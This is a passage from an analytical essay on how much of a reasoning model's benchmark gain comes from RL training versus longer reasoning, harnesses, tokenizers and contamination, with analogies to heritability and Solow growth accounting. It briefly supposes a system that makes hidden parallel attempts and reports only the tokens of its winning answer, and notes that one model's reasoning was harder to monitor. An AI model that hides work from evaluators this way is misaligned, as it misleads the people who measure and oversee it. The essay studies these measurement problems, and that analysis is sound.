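The changes in score and token use from one model to the next can differ greatly between tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at max effort. On the company's general Intelligence Index, both models scored 61, and GPT-6 Astra wrote about 10% fewer tokens. On its Coding Agent Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher and used a third as many tokens.

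Even though the scores on the general index are equal, scores on individual tests changed in both directions. GPT-6 Astra gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam but lost 2 to 3 points on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The curve for the index averages these tests, so it can stay the same even when the curves for individual tests change.

Counting only output tokens also misses part of the saving. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for every kind of token, but the cost per task rose by only 75%. Total token use, weighted by price, must therefore have fallen by about 30% (1.75 ÷ 2.5 = 0.70), three times the fall in output tokens. The rest of the saving presumably came from processing fewer input tokens, for example by making fewer tool calls.

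According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4 points higher on the Intelligence Index than GPT-6 Sol but used 10–30% more tokens across its effort settings. Some of the gain could therefore come from using more tokens rather than from scoring higher with the same number of tokens.

GPT-6 Astra's slope gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain extra tokens could explain. GPT-6 Astra gained 5.8 points per doubling of tokens over its whole range and 2.7 over its last step, so 30% more tokens, or 0.38 doublings, would add between 1.0 and 2.2 points. An increase of 10% would add less than a point. If GPT-6 Sol's curve has a similar slope, at least 1.8 of its 4 points come from an upward shift of the curve, and perhaps as many as 3.6. The slope comes from a different model and probably a different version of the index, but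 even with 30% more tokens, it would have to be nearly twice GPT-6 Astra's whole-range slope for extra tokens to explain the whole gain.

Plotting cost instead of tokens reverses the direction of the horizontal shift. GPT-6.1 Sol generated more tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task ($0.72 instead of $1.05). OpenAI had kept most prices the same but halved the price of rereading stored input, which agents do constantly.

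The measured gain also depends on which effort settings are compared. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-6 Sol by 3 points when both ran at max effort. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher at extra high than at max, so its gain is 6 points if its extra high score is compared with GPT-6 Sol's max score. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which doesn't hold reasoning length equal.

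In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on the Intelligence Index than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also places it on the token frontier, the set of models and settings that no other model outscores without using more tokens. OpenAI's models made up most of this frontier, and the only other model on it was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On the Coding Agent Index, however, GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol.

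A frontier helps in choosing a model, but it can't show how much a model gains from longer reasoning, because its points come from models with different weights, like the checkpoints on the ByteDance line.

Artificial Analysis also revises its index, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the version used in September and about 57 on the one used in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62. Comparing the two launch scores would show a gain of about 1 point instead of about 5.

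### Ord's comparison of o3 and GPT-5

Ord connects a shift left, where a model needs fewer tokens to reach the same score, with RL training. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, and on GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. Ord had estimated from OpenAI's charts that 10 times as much RL training raises scores about as much as using 3 times as many tokens. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 would fit that estimate if OpenAI had used 10 times as much RL compute for GPT-5 as for o3.

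The GPT-5 comparison is a fairly weak consistency check, because Ord has no published figure for GPT-5's RL compute and any other change that made each token more productive would fit the result equally well. The comparison between o1 and o3 is better evidence, since the tenfold increase in RL compute is known and the token saving was also about threefold.

Under Ord's rule, RL compute must grow by the square of the token saving, so the 8.6-fold saving in the FrontierMath example would take about 74 times as much RL compute. OpenAI would have needed that increase within eight months, whereas Josh You had expected growth to slow to about fourfold a year. This suggests that either RL training had become much more efficient, as Epoch AI thinks likely, or much of the saving had other causes.

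### Changes made before RL training

A developer may build a new release on a newly pre-trained model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-5.5 "a new base" and "a new pre-train", as quoted on LifeArchitect's page *GPT 6*. He also said that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 processors, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. That figure doesn't show how the computing was divided between pre-training and RL. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, RL and alignment together. The uncertainty over whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet began from 3.5 Sonnet therefore applies to later models too.

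Better pre-training raises the score from which RL training begins and also speeds up improvement during RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then on written reasoning about chess, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. Models with longer pre-training improved faster during RL and ended with higher scores. The same was true of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. So even if a developer published the RL compute used for two releases, the same RL training could have improved one model more than the other.

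The models in the FrontierMath comparison probably also differ in size. The name o4-mini indicates a small model, while GPT-5.2's higher price per token suggests that it uses more computation per token. If price were proportional to computation, the 8.6-fold saving in tokens would be only a threefold saving in computation. Prices also include profit, so the true saving could be larger or smaller.

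A larger model can gain more from the same amount of reasoning. Laber and colleagues found this among models distilled from R1, none of which had its own RL training. The effect of size is easier to examine when a developer releases two sizes together. OpenAI plotted accuracy against tokens separately for its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, using the same three effort settings. For most pairs of commercial models, outsiders don't know either model's size.

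Successive models of the same size can differ in their training data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work that added a stage developers call mid-training, which continues pre-training on a small set of high-quality reasoning examples before imitation and RL. Performance improved substantially afterwards, especially in mathematics. Mid-training may also explain why Qwen models respond to RL much better than Llama models, since Llama models that had mid-training on structured reasoning caught up with stronger Qwen models after RL.

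OpenAI also changed its data between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports that its alignment work ranged from the mix of pre-training data to how it graded answers during RL. OpenAI made these changes to improve behavior, but they mean that the two models differ in more than the amount of RL training.

### Solving problems without written reasoning

Models have also become better at solving problems without writing any reasoning, using only the few steps that fit into one pass through their layers. Epoch AI says this ability appears to be growing exponentially and doesn't seem to come from RL, and that further growth may require larger models. It refers readers to a post by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the related point that scaling up RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into each pass.

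Better pre-training could shift an accuracy-token curve left even if RL training stayed the same. Suppose a problem takes 60 sequential steps and a model can do two before it has to write down a result, so it needs 30 written results. If better pre-training lets it do three steps at a time, it needs only 20, and its reasoning becomes a third shorter. Someone who saw only the two token counts might think RL training had taught the model to be concise.

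GPT-6 Astra may be an example of this. OpenAI found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and gives the model's "ability to solve problems with fewer written steps" as one reason. In that explanation, OpenAI doesn't say which stage of training produced the ability.

The same trend complicates comparisons at short lengths. Ord's RL boost of 4 to 9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the gain at 3.5 Sonnet's response length, where an improvement in unwritten reasoning would show. Epoch AI's reply gives no figures for the trend, so it is unclear how much of the boost the trend could explain.

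### Tokens that don't measure the same thing

A token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the model's new tokenizer could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 from the same input, depending on the content type. Opus 4.7 was apparently the first Claude model to change the tokenizer, according to Simon Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*.

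If the same ratio holds for text the model writes, a model that shortened its reasoning by 20% could still use 8% more tokens (0.80 × 1.35 = 1.08). This effect can be as large as the 10–30% difference between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Comparing models from different companies on one token frontier has the same problem, since they generally use different tokenizers.

Counting characters would avoid this, but developers usually hide the full reasoning text of commercial models. Correcting for the tokenizer wouldn't have been enough for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic says the model also thinks more at higher effort settings.

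A system can also make several attempts at once. EWM, a Swiss web agency, describes an "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 that coordinates several agents in parallel. Because OpenAI announced the setting, testers can leave it out or count all its tokens. But they would undercount the tokens of a system that made parallel attempts internally and reported only the tokens in the answer it returned.

If the guesser makes eight guesses of 500 tokens each, it uses 4,000 tokens and succeeds 83% of the time, provided it can recognize a right answer. If it reported only the successful guess, its accuracy would seem to have risen from 20% to 83% while its length stayed at 500 tokens. The comparisons above contain no evidence of such hidden attempts, but outsiders would struggle to detect them.

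### Tools and test harnesses

A model's score also depends on the harness, the program that shows the model each problem and carries out its actions. This is unusually clear in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games where a high score means solving the games in few actions compared with people.

ARC-AGI-3's original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion with summaries raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to a sixth. The model's weights did not change, but a difference like this between two releases would have looked like a large advance in both accuracy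 and efficiency.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on a different set of games, most of which developers can't see:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

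Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard harness, but less than 1 point in the harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning, where it was already near the maximum score. The apparent benefit of more reasoning therefore depended almost entirely on whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens when it had that access.

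Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the scores came from different harnesses. With both models in the standard harness, the gain is about 55 points, and changing GPT-6 Astra's harness adds the other 37. We would need GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games with its reasoning kept to split the gain in the other order, changing the harness before the model. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be used for this because it comes from the public games.

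Smaller differences in testing are common. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI mentions the message only for that model's scores. OpenAI's claim of 1.9 times faster computer use is likewise for the new model combined with an updated harness.

Tools can also replace written reasoning. Our World in Data notes that models may run Python while working on FrontierMath problems. A model that has learned to use a program for a long calculation writes fewer tokens than one that works through it in text. If RL training taught it to do this, then RL reduced the token count, but the model may not reason any better without the tool.

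### Test problems in the training data

Contamination means that test problems or their answers are in a model's training data. It can shift a curve up and to the left, because a model that has memorized an answer can give it after very little reasoning. Newer models are usually trained on more recent data, which is more likely to include a published test.

Evaluators looked for contamination in at least one case and found none. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 problems in the benchmark's hardest tier, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 shared problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones. If access had helped, the model should have solved a higher percentage of the shared problems, unless the withheld ones happened to be much easier.

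OpenAI used newer problems as another check. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, but both might have seen discussions of the older flaws. On a new version that used only flaws from June to August 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. GPT-6 Astra's lead in points is larger on the new problems, so contamination can't explain the whole difference between the models. Both models scored far lower on the new version, either because its problems are harder or because familiarity had helped with the old ones.

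### A controlled experiment on the stages of training

To find out what RL training contributed to a new generation, a developer would have to change one stage of training and hold the others fixed. Zhang, Neubig and Yue did this on a small scale in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025; ICML 2026). They used models with 100 million parameters and arithmetic word problems written by a program. They could set the number of operations in each problem and its setting, such as a zoo or a school, and they used separate data for each stage. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct.

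In the first experiment, they pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained copies of it with GRPO on problems of different difficulty. On the familiar problems, RL training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42% when the training problems were just beyond the model's range, with 11 to 14 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

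Differences in how much room for improvement pre-training leaves could explain some of the conflicting results on whether RL training adds new solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, while several studies that found new solutions used unfamiliar tasks.

In their second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue held the RL training fixed and varied only how much of the pre-training data consisted of very simple problems, with two operations each, in a setting otherwise absent from pre-training. RL training failed to teach the model to solve problems in that setting when the share was 0% or 0.1%, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Someone comparing the finished models might credit the large difference between them to better RL, when it was caused by a small difference in the pre-training data.

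They also compared mid-training with RL at equal computing cost. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

RL cost ≈ 5/3 × problems × responses per problem × tokens per response

Training on one RL problem, with six responses of up to 2,048 tokens each, took as much compute as mid-training on about 20,500 tokens. Using 20% of the compute for RL and the rest for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, using 80% for RL worked better. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems, so a release that added a mid-training stage could improve even if its developer used less compute for RL.

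The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial models. The experiment also does not control for reasoning length. A problem with 20 operations needs a longer written solution than one with 10, so a model that solves it must learn both to write more steps and to get each one right.

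## How genetics and economics split joint causes

Geneticists and economists were trying to divide results between causes that work together long before anyone trained a model to write more steps and get each one right. Geneticists wanted to know how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from environment, while economists wanted to know how much growth comes from better technology and how much from more capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). Both fields have formulas that turn almost any data into a pair of shares. Critics in both fields have mostly accepted the arithmetic but disputed what the shares mean.

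### Heritability as a share of variation

Heritability describes differences among the members of a population. Geneticists measure those differences by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

heritability = variance from genetic differences ÷ total variance

In an invented example, two varieties of a plant grow to these heights:

| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
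| Variety A | 80 cm | 100 cm |
| Variety B | 90 cm | 110 cm |

In a field with equal numbers of all four kinds of plant, variety A averages 90 cm and variety B 100 cm. Each average is 5 cm from the overall mean, so the genetic variance is 5² = 25. Plants average 85 cm in poor soil and 105 cm in rich soil, each 10 cm from the mean, so the variance from soil is 100. Heritability is 25 ÷ 125, or 20%. If the farmer then improves most of the poor soil, so that 90% of the plants grow in rich soil, the variance from soil drops to 36 and heritability rises to 41%. If all the soil is rich, heritability is 100%. The genes are the same in all three cases, and variety B is 10 cm taller than variety A in either soil.

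A heritability of 20% therefore doesn't mean that genes supplied 22 cm of a 110 cm plant. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) argues that no such figure exists for an individual when the causes interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Geneticists avoid the problem by studying how far individuals differ from the population average. Lewontin objects that they changed the question "almost without noticing it" and then used the result to answer the original one.

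People with phenylketonuria, for example, inherit two faulty copies of a particular gene and can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. If they eat an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain during childhood, but a special diet started soon after birth prevents most of the damage. In a population where everyone eats an ordinary diet, genes explain nearly all the variation in who suffers this damage. Among people who all have two faulty copies but eat different diets, diet explains the variation. Lewontin notes more generally that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. The damage requires both the gene and the diet, just as the guesser's 63-point gain required both training and extra guesses.

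### Reaction curves that cross

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study norms of reaction instead. A norm of reaction is a curve that shows the trait that one genotype (a particular set of genes) produces in each environment. The curve of accuracy against tokens for one set of weights is the same kind of object, with tokens in place of an environmental variable such as temperature.

When the curves of two genotypes cross, variance shares can mislead badly. Suppose that two genotypes of an insect have these survival rates:

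| | Cool | Mild | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Genotype 2 | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Half the insects have each genotype. Within each genotype, 80% live in mild places, 10% in cool ones and 10% in warm ones. Both genotypes average 50%, so heritability is zero, even though genotype determines whether temperature has any effect. The total variance is 40, half from temperature and half from the interaction between genotype and temperature.

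The psychologist Arthur Jensen had explained genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. Lewontin calls this an error. The insects have a genetic variance of zero, so Jensen's explanation implies that no variation would remain if they all lived in warm places. In fact the total variance would rise from 40 to 100, all of it genetic. Giving every insect genotype 2 would also raise the total, from 40 to 80. Removing a source of variation can increase the total because each source affects how much the other matters.

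Lewontin redrew data from the geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes survived poorly at every temperature, but survival for most varied with temperature, and many of the survival curves crossed.

The same calculation can be applied to the JetBrains results for Qwen, whose accuracy curves crossed after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens. These are the shares of variance for two pairs of token budgets, giving equal weight to the four accuracies in each case:

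| Budgets compared | Training | Budget | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 8,000 tokens | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 8,000 and 64,000 tokens | 3% | 53% | 44% |

Training's share falls from 75% to 3% even though the two sets of weights are the same in both rows. In the second row, training raises accuracy by 42 points at the smaller budget and lowers it by 25 at the larger one, so these effects mostly cancel in the average. The 6% interaction in the first row illustrates Lewontin's warning against treating a small interaction as evidence that two causes simply add up. An analysis over a narrow range usually underestimates how much the causes interact over the whole range.

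Lewontin also points out that genotypes can affect which environments organisms live in. A heat-sensitive animal may seek out cool places, for example, and an analysis of variance may then count the benefit of the cool place as genetic. Genes can also affect how other people treat someone. If employers discriminate by skin color, genes that affect skin color also affect income, and the analysis will find that economic success is heritable. This problem is even closer to the one with reasoning models, because RL training also changes how long a model reasons. Comparing models at their usual lengths therefore attributes the benefit of the extra length to the weights.

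### What the shares can predict

Defenders of heritability reply that it still makes useful predictions within a stated population. Animal breeders use it this way:

change in the next generation's average = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the population)

If the sheep in a flock grow 4 kg of wool a year on average, the chosen parents average 5 kg, and heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average about 4.3 kg under the same conditions. The breeder doesn't need to know how much of any one sheep's wool is due to genes. Lewontin accepts this use of heritability, but notes that it requires the part of the genetic variance that comes from effects that add up, not all of it. He considers such predictions unimportant for people, because human culture changes much faster than human genes do. He recommends that researchers "stop the endless search for better methods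 of estimating useless quantities".

Later writers have disagreed about how far Lewontin's criticism should go. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, extends it to populations, arguing that even when one factor really is responsible for more of the variation than another, analysis of variance is a poor way to measure this. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples confuse statistical effects with measurable factors. Knowing that one variety grows taller on average doesn't identify the genes responsible. Lewontin's curves put temperature on the axis, which makes it easy to forget how much work it takes to find such a factor. For reasoning models, the equivalent mistake would be to treat "RL training" as one measurable factor, when it may include better methods, clearer answer formats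 and a greater tendency to finish on time.

In 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober asked when it makes sense to apportion responsibility among causes, and distinguished how much a cause contributed to an outcome from whether it made a difference. Physicists can sometimes calculate how much each cause contributed. When gravity and an electric field both accelerate a particle, the two accelerations add up, and a physicist can calculate each one without knowing anything about other particles. Biologists have no comparable theory for genes and soil. Even in the first plant example, where the effects of genes and soil add up, they can divide only the differences in height between plants. Variety B's genes make it 10 cm taller than variety A, but there is no height that a plant would reach with soil and no genes.

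A gain from RL training is a difference between two accuracies, so dividing it between causes is more feasible than dividing a plant's height between genes and environment. If the effects of training and reasoning length add up, each accounts for a definite share of the gain. If they interact, part of the gain requires both and has no definite split between them.

Lewontin distinguishes dividing credit between joint causes from finding out which of two alternative causes produced a particular case, such as whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or many common ones. Even when credit can't be divided, an experimenter could similarly sort problems into those the trained model solves even with brief reasoning and those it solves only with long reasoning. This would show where long reasoning matters without assigning it a percentage of any single solution.

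### Solow's growth accounting

Economists face the problem with whole countries, which they can't breed or grow in a greenhouse. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow showed how to divide growth using figures that governments already collect. Solow began with a production function, which gives the output that an economy can produce from its capital K and its hours of labor L, multiplied by a level of technology A:

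output = A × F(K, L)

Over a short period, each of the three can change output a little. Dividing these changes by output turns them into growth rates:

growth of output = growth of A + a × growth of K + b × growth of L

Here a is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%, and b is the same for labor. Nobody can observe a directly. But if competition makes firms pay for capital what an extra unit of it adds to output, a equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If doubling both capital and labor would double output, then a and b add up to 1. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives:

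growth of output per hour = growth of A + a × growth of capital per hour

Economists can measure everything here except the growth of A, so they calculate that growth as the remainder, called the Solow residual. Solow applied this method to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled. Additional capital accounted for one eighth of the increase and technical change for seven eighths.

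Solow used "technical change" for anything that shifted the production function, including better education. His residual measure of it also contains errors in measuring capital. Ord's estimate of the RL boost for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same kind of residual, so it can also include other causes and measurement errors.

### Nelson's objection

In *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting*, Nelson (1973) objected that there is no sensible way to divide credit among inputs that depend on each other. New technology often needs new machines, and the machines need workers who know how to use them. Growth in one input therefore makes the others more valuable.

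The interaction between two small changes is tiny, so it causes little trouble. But growth over forty years is a large change. If better technology alone would double output, and so would more capital alone, then in the simplest production functions both together would quadruple it. Starting from 100, each alone adds 100 and both together add 300, so 100 of the gain requires both. The interaction disappears in logarithms, because the log of a quadrupling is the sum of the logs of two doublings. Growth accountants work with growth rates for much the same reason.

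Logarithms can't help when the inputs are useless without each other. Suppose a firm with 10 trucks and 10 drivers delivers 10 loads a day. Adding 10 trucks or 10 drivers alone would not increase deliveries, but adding both would add 10 loads a day. If the owners of the trucks receive 40% of the firm's income, the accounting formula attributes 40% of the growth to trucks. That percentage reflects how the firm divides its income, but the whole increase depended on the extra trucks as well as the extra drivers.

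Economists kept using growth accounting despite the objection. Hulten (2009) describes it as the main quantitative tool for understanding how incomes have grown, and traces its development from a simple division between capital and productivity to versions in which the two affect each other. Under its assumptions, a government can use it to estimate roughly how much output would rise with slightly more investment, but it is less reliable for estimating what the country would have been like without forty years of investment.

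### Capital that better technology brings about

The closest economic parallel to RL training and reasoning length arises when better technology causes capital to grow. Better technology raises output, and if people save a constant fraction of their income, they save more, which pays for more machines. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, points out that the usual method misstates the impact of productivity because the economy itself produces capital.

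A common production function makes the problem easy to see. Let y be output per worker, k capital per worker and E the efficiency that technology gives each worker. With a capital share of one third:

y = k^(1/3) × E^(2/3)

growth of y = ⅓ × growth of k + ⅔ × growth of E

On a steady growth path, the ratio of capital to output stays constant, so y, k and E all grow at the same rate. If that rate is 3% a year, the standard method attributes 1 percentage point of the growth to capital and 2 to technology.

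Dividing both sides of the first equation by y^(1/3) and rearranging gives another form of it:

y = (k ÷ y)^(1/2) × E

The economists Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare used this kind of accounting in 1997 to compare countries. It credits capital only when capital grows faster than output. On a steady growth path, capital doesn't grow faster than output, so technology gets credit for all 3 points.

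Both calculations are right. If workers had received the new technology but no additional capital, output per worker would have grown by 2% a year, so a third of the growth depended on more capital. If technology had not improved and people had kept saving the same fraction of their income, output per worker would eventually have stopped growing. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so savings would eventually be just enough to replace worn-out machines and equip new workers. In that sense, technology was responsible for all of the growth.

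The second method can still attribute some growth to capital, for example when people begin to save more. Suppose output per worker quadruples while the ratio of capital to output rises from 2 to 3, so that capital per worker grows sixfold. The standard method attributes 43% of the growth, measured in logarithms, to capital. The method based on the capital-output ratio attributes 15% to capital, which is the effect of the rise in the ratio alone.

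The steady growth path is an idealization that Nelson would not have accepted as a description of real economies. According to *Technology and Growth*, a review of a later book by Nelson in Issues in Science and Technology, he saw the economy as constantly out of balance because of technological change, with a future that depends on its history and can't be predicted. If he was right, there may be no reliable rule for how much capital a given technology leads to.

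For reasoning models, technology corresponds to the trained weights and capital to the extra tokens. In the invented example of a 60-point gain, holding length fixed at the starting model's level attributes 10 points to training and 50 to length. The other method attributes all 60 to training if the starting model would never have reasoned at length without it. The methods differ even more on the parity experiment, where one attributes the entire 50-point gain to length and the other attributes it all to RL training. Longer reasoning that comes from a source other than training resembles a rise in saving. The opening "Okay" made Olmo write more without any RL, so those extra tokens can't be credited to training.

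The parallel is weaker on how much extra length a given amount of training should produce. Economists have a theory that links technology to capital through saving, and it predicts a constant ratio of capital to output on a steady growth path. Nobody has a similar rule for reasoning length. Training made R1-Zero's responses much longer and the JetBrains models' responses much shorter. The token cap, the difficulty of the problems and the details of the reward all affect the result. An estimate that credits training with the length it causes therefore describes a particular training run, and another developer's run could change length quite differently.

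### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

In AI research, too, the size of a gain can depend on where it is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares LSTMs, an older type of network, with the transformers that replaced them, using small models trained for the comparison, with at most 29 million parameters. It calculates that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

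The fitted curves imply that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. If the curves are extended to the scale of large models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers would be worth a factor of about 350. This extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and is very sensitive to the slopes. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moves the estimate for all algorithmic progress from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The measured growth in the advantage from 7.9 to 29 doesn't depend on the extrapolation, and it is enough to show that the advantage changes with compute. Similarly, the effect of RL training depends on the token budget, so any estimate of that effect needs to state the budget.

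The choice of baseline matters as much as the scale. The team considered a series of newer mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, and assumed that developers train each one with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. The gain from RL training also depends heavily on the baseline, as when RL helped a raw model much more than one already distilled from R1.

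The team also found that multiplying the benefits of individual improvements can overstate their combined benefit. This method predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. The team had estimated most of the individual benefits by replacing one part of a modern transformer with an older version. They suggest that an old part may do worse in a modern design than it did in its original one. If so, the replacements made the new parts look more valuable than they were.

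Cutting a trained model's reasoning short may similarly exaggerate the importance of length, because the model may have begun a slow method that it can't finish. The measured loss includes the effect of using a method too slow for the token limit, as well as the value of the missing tokens.

### What experiments on models can and can't fix

Much of the difficulty of splitting joint causes in genetics and economics comes from a lack of experiments. Lewontin notes that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because the same genotype can't be tested in a variety of environments. He adds that such measurements are rare even for plants and animals. Economists can't rerun the American economy of 1909 with its old technology and the capital of 1949. Heritability and the Solow residual are partly substitutes for those missing observations.

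Researchers with access to a model's weights before and after training can run both sets of weights on the same problems at every budget, as the JetBrains team did, and plot the two curves directly. They don't have to infer the value of extra tokens from prices, as Solow inferred the value of capital from incomes, or rely on whatever mixture of models and budgets people happen to use. Outsiders studying commercial models are usually closer to the economist's position, because the starting weights are private.

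Plant experiments, though, can give both groups the same treatment more exactly than experiments that fix a model's reasoning length. A greenhouse set to 21 °C gives both varieties the same temperature, whatever their genes. A token budget limits how much a model may write, but the model's own weights produce the reasoning. Two models that each write 6,000 tokens write different text, so holding length fixed doesn't give them the same treatment.
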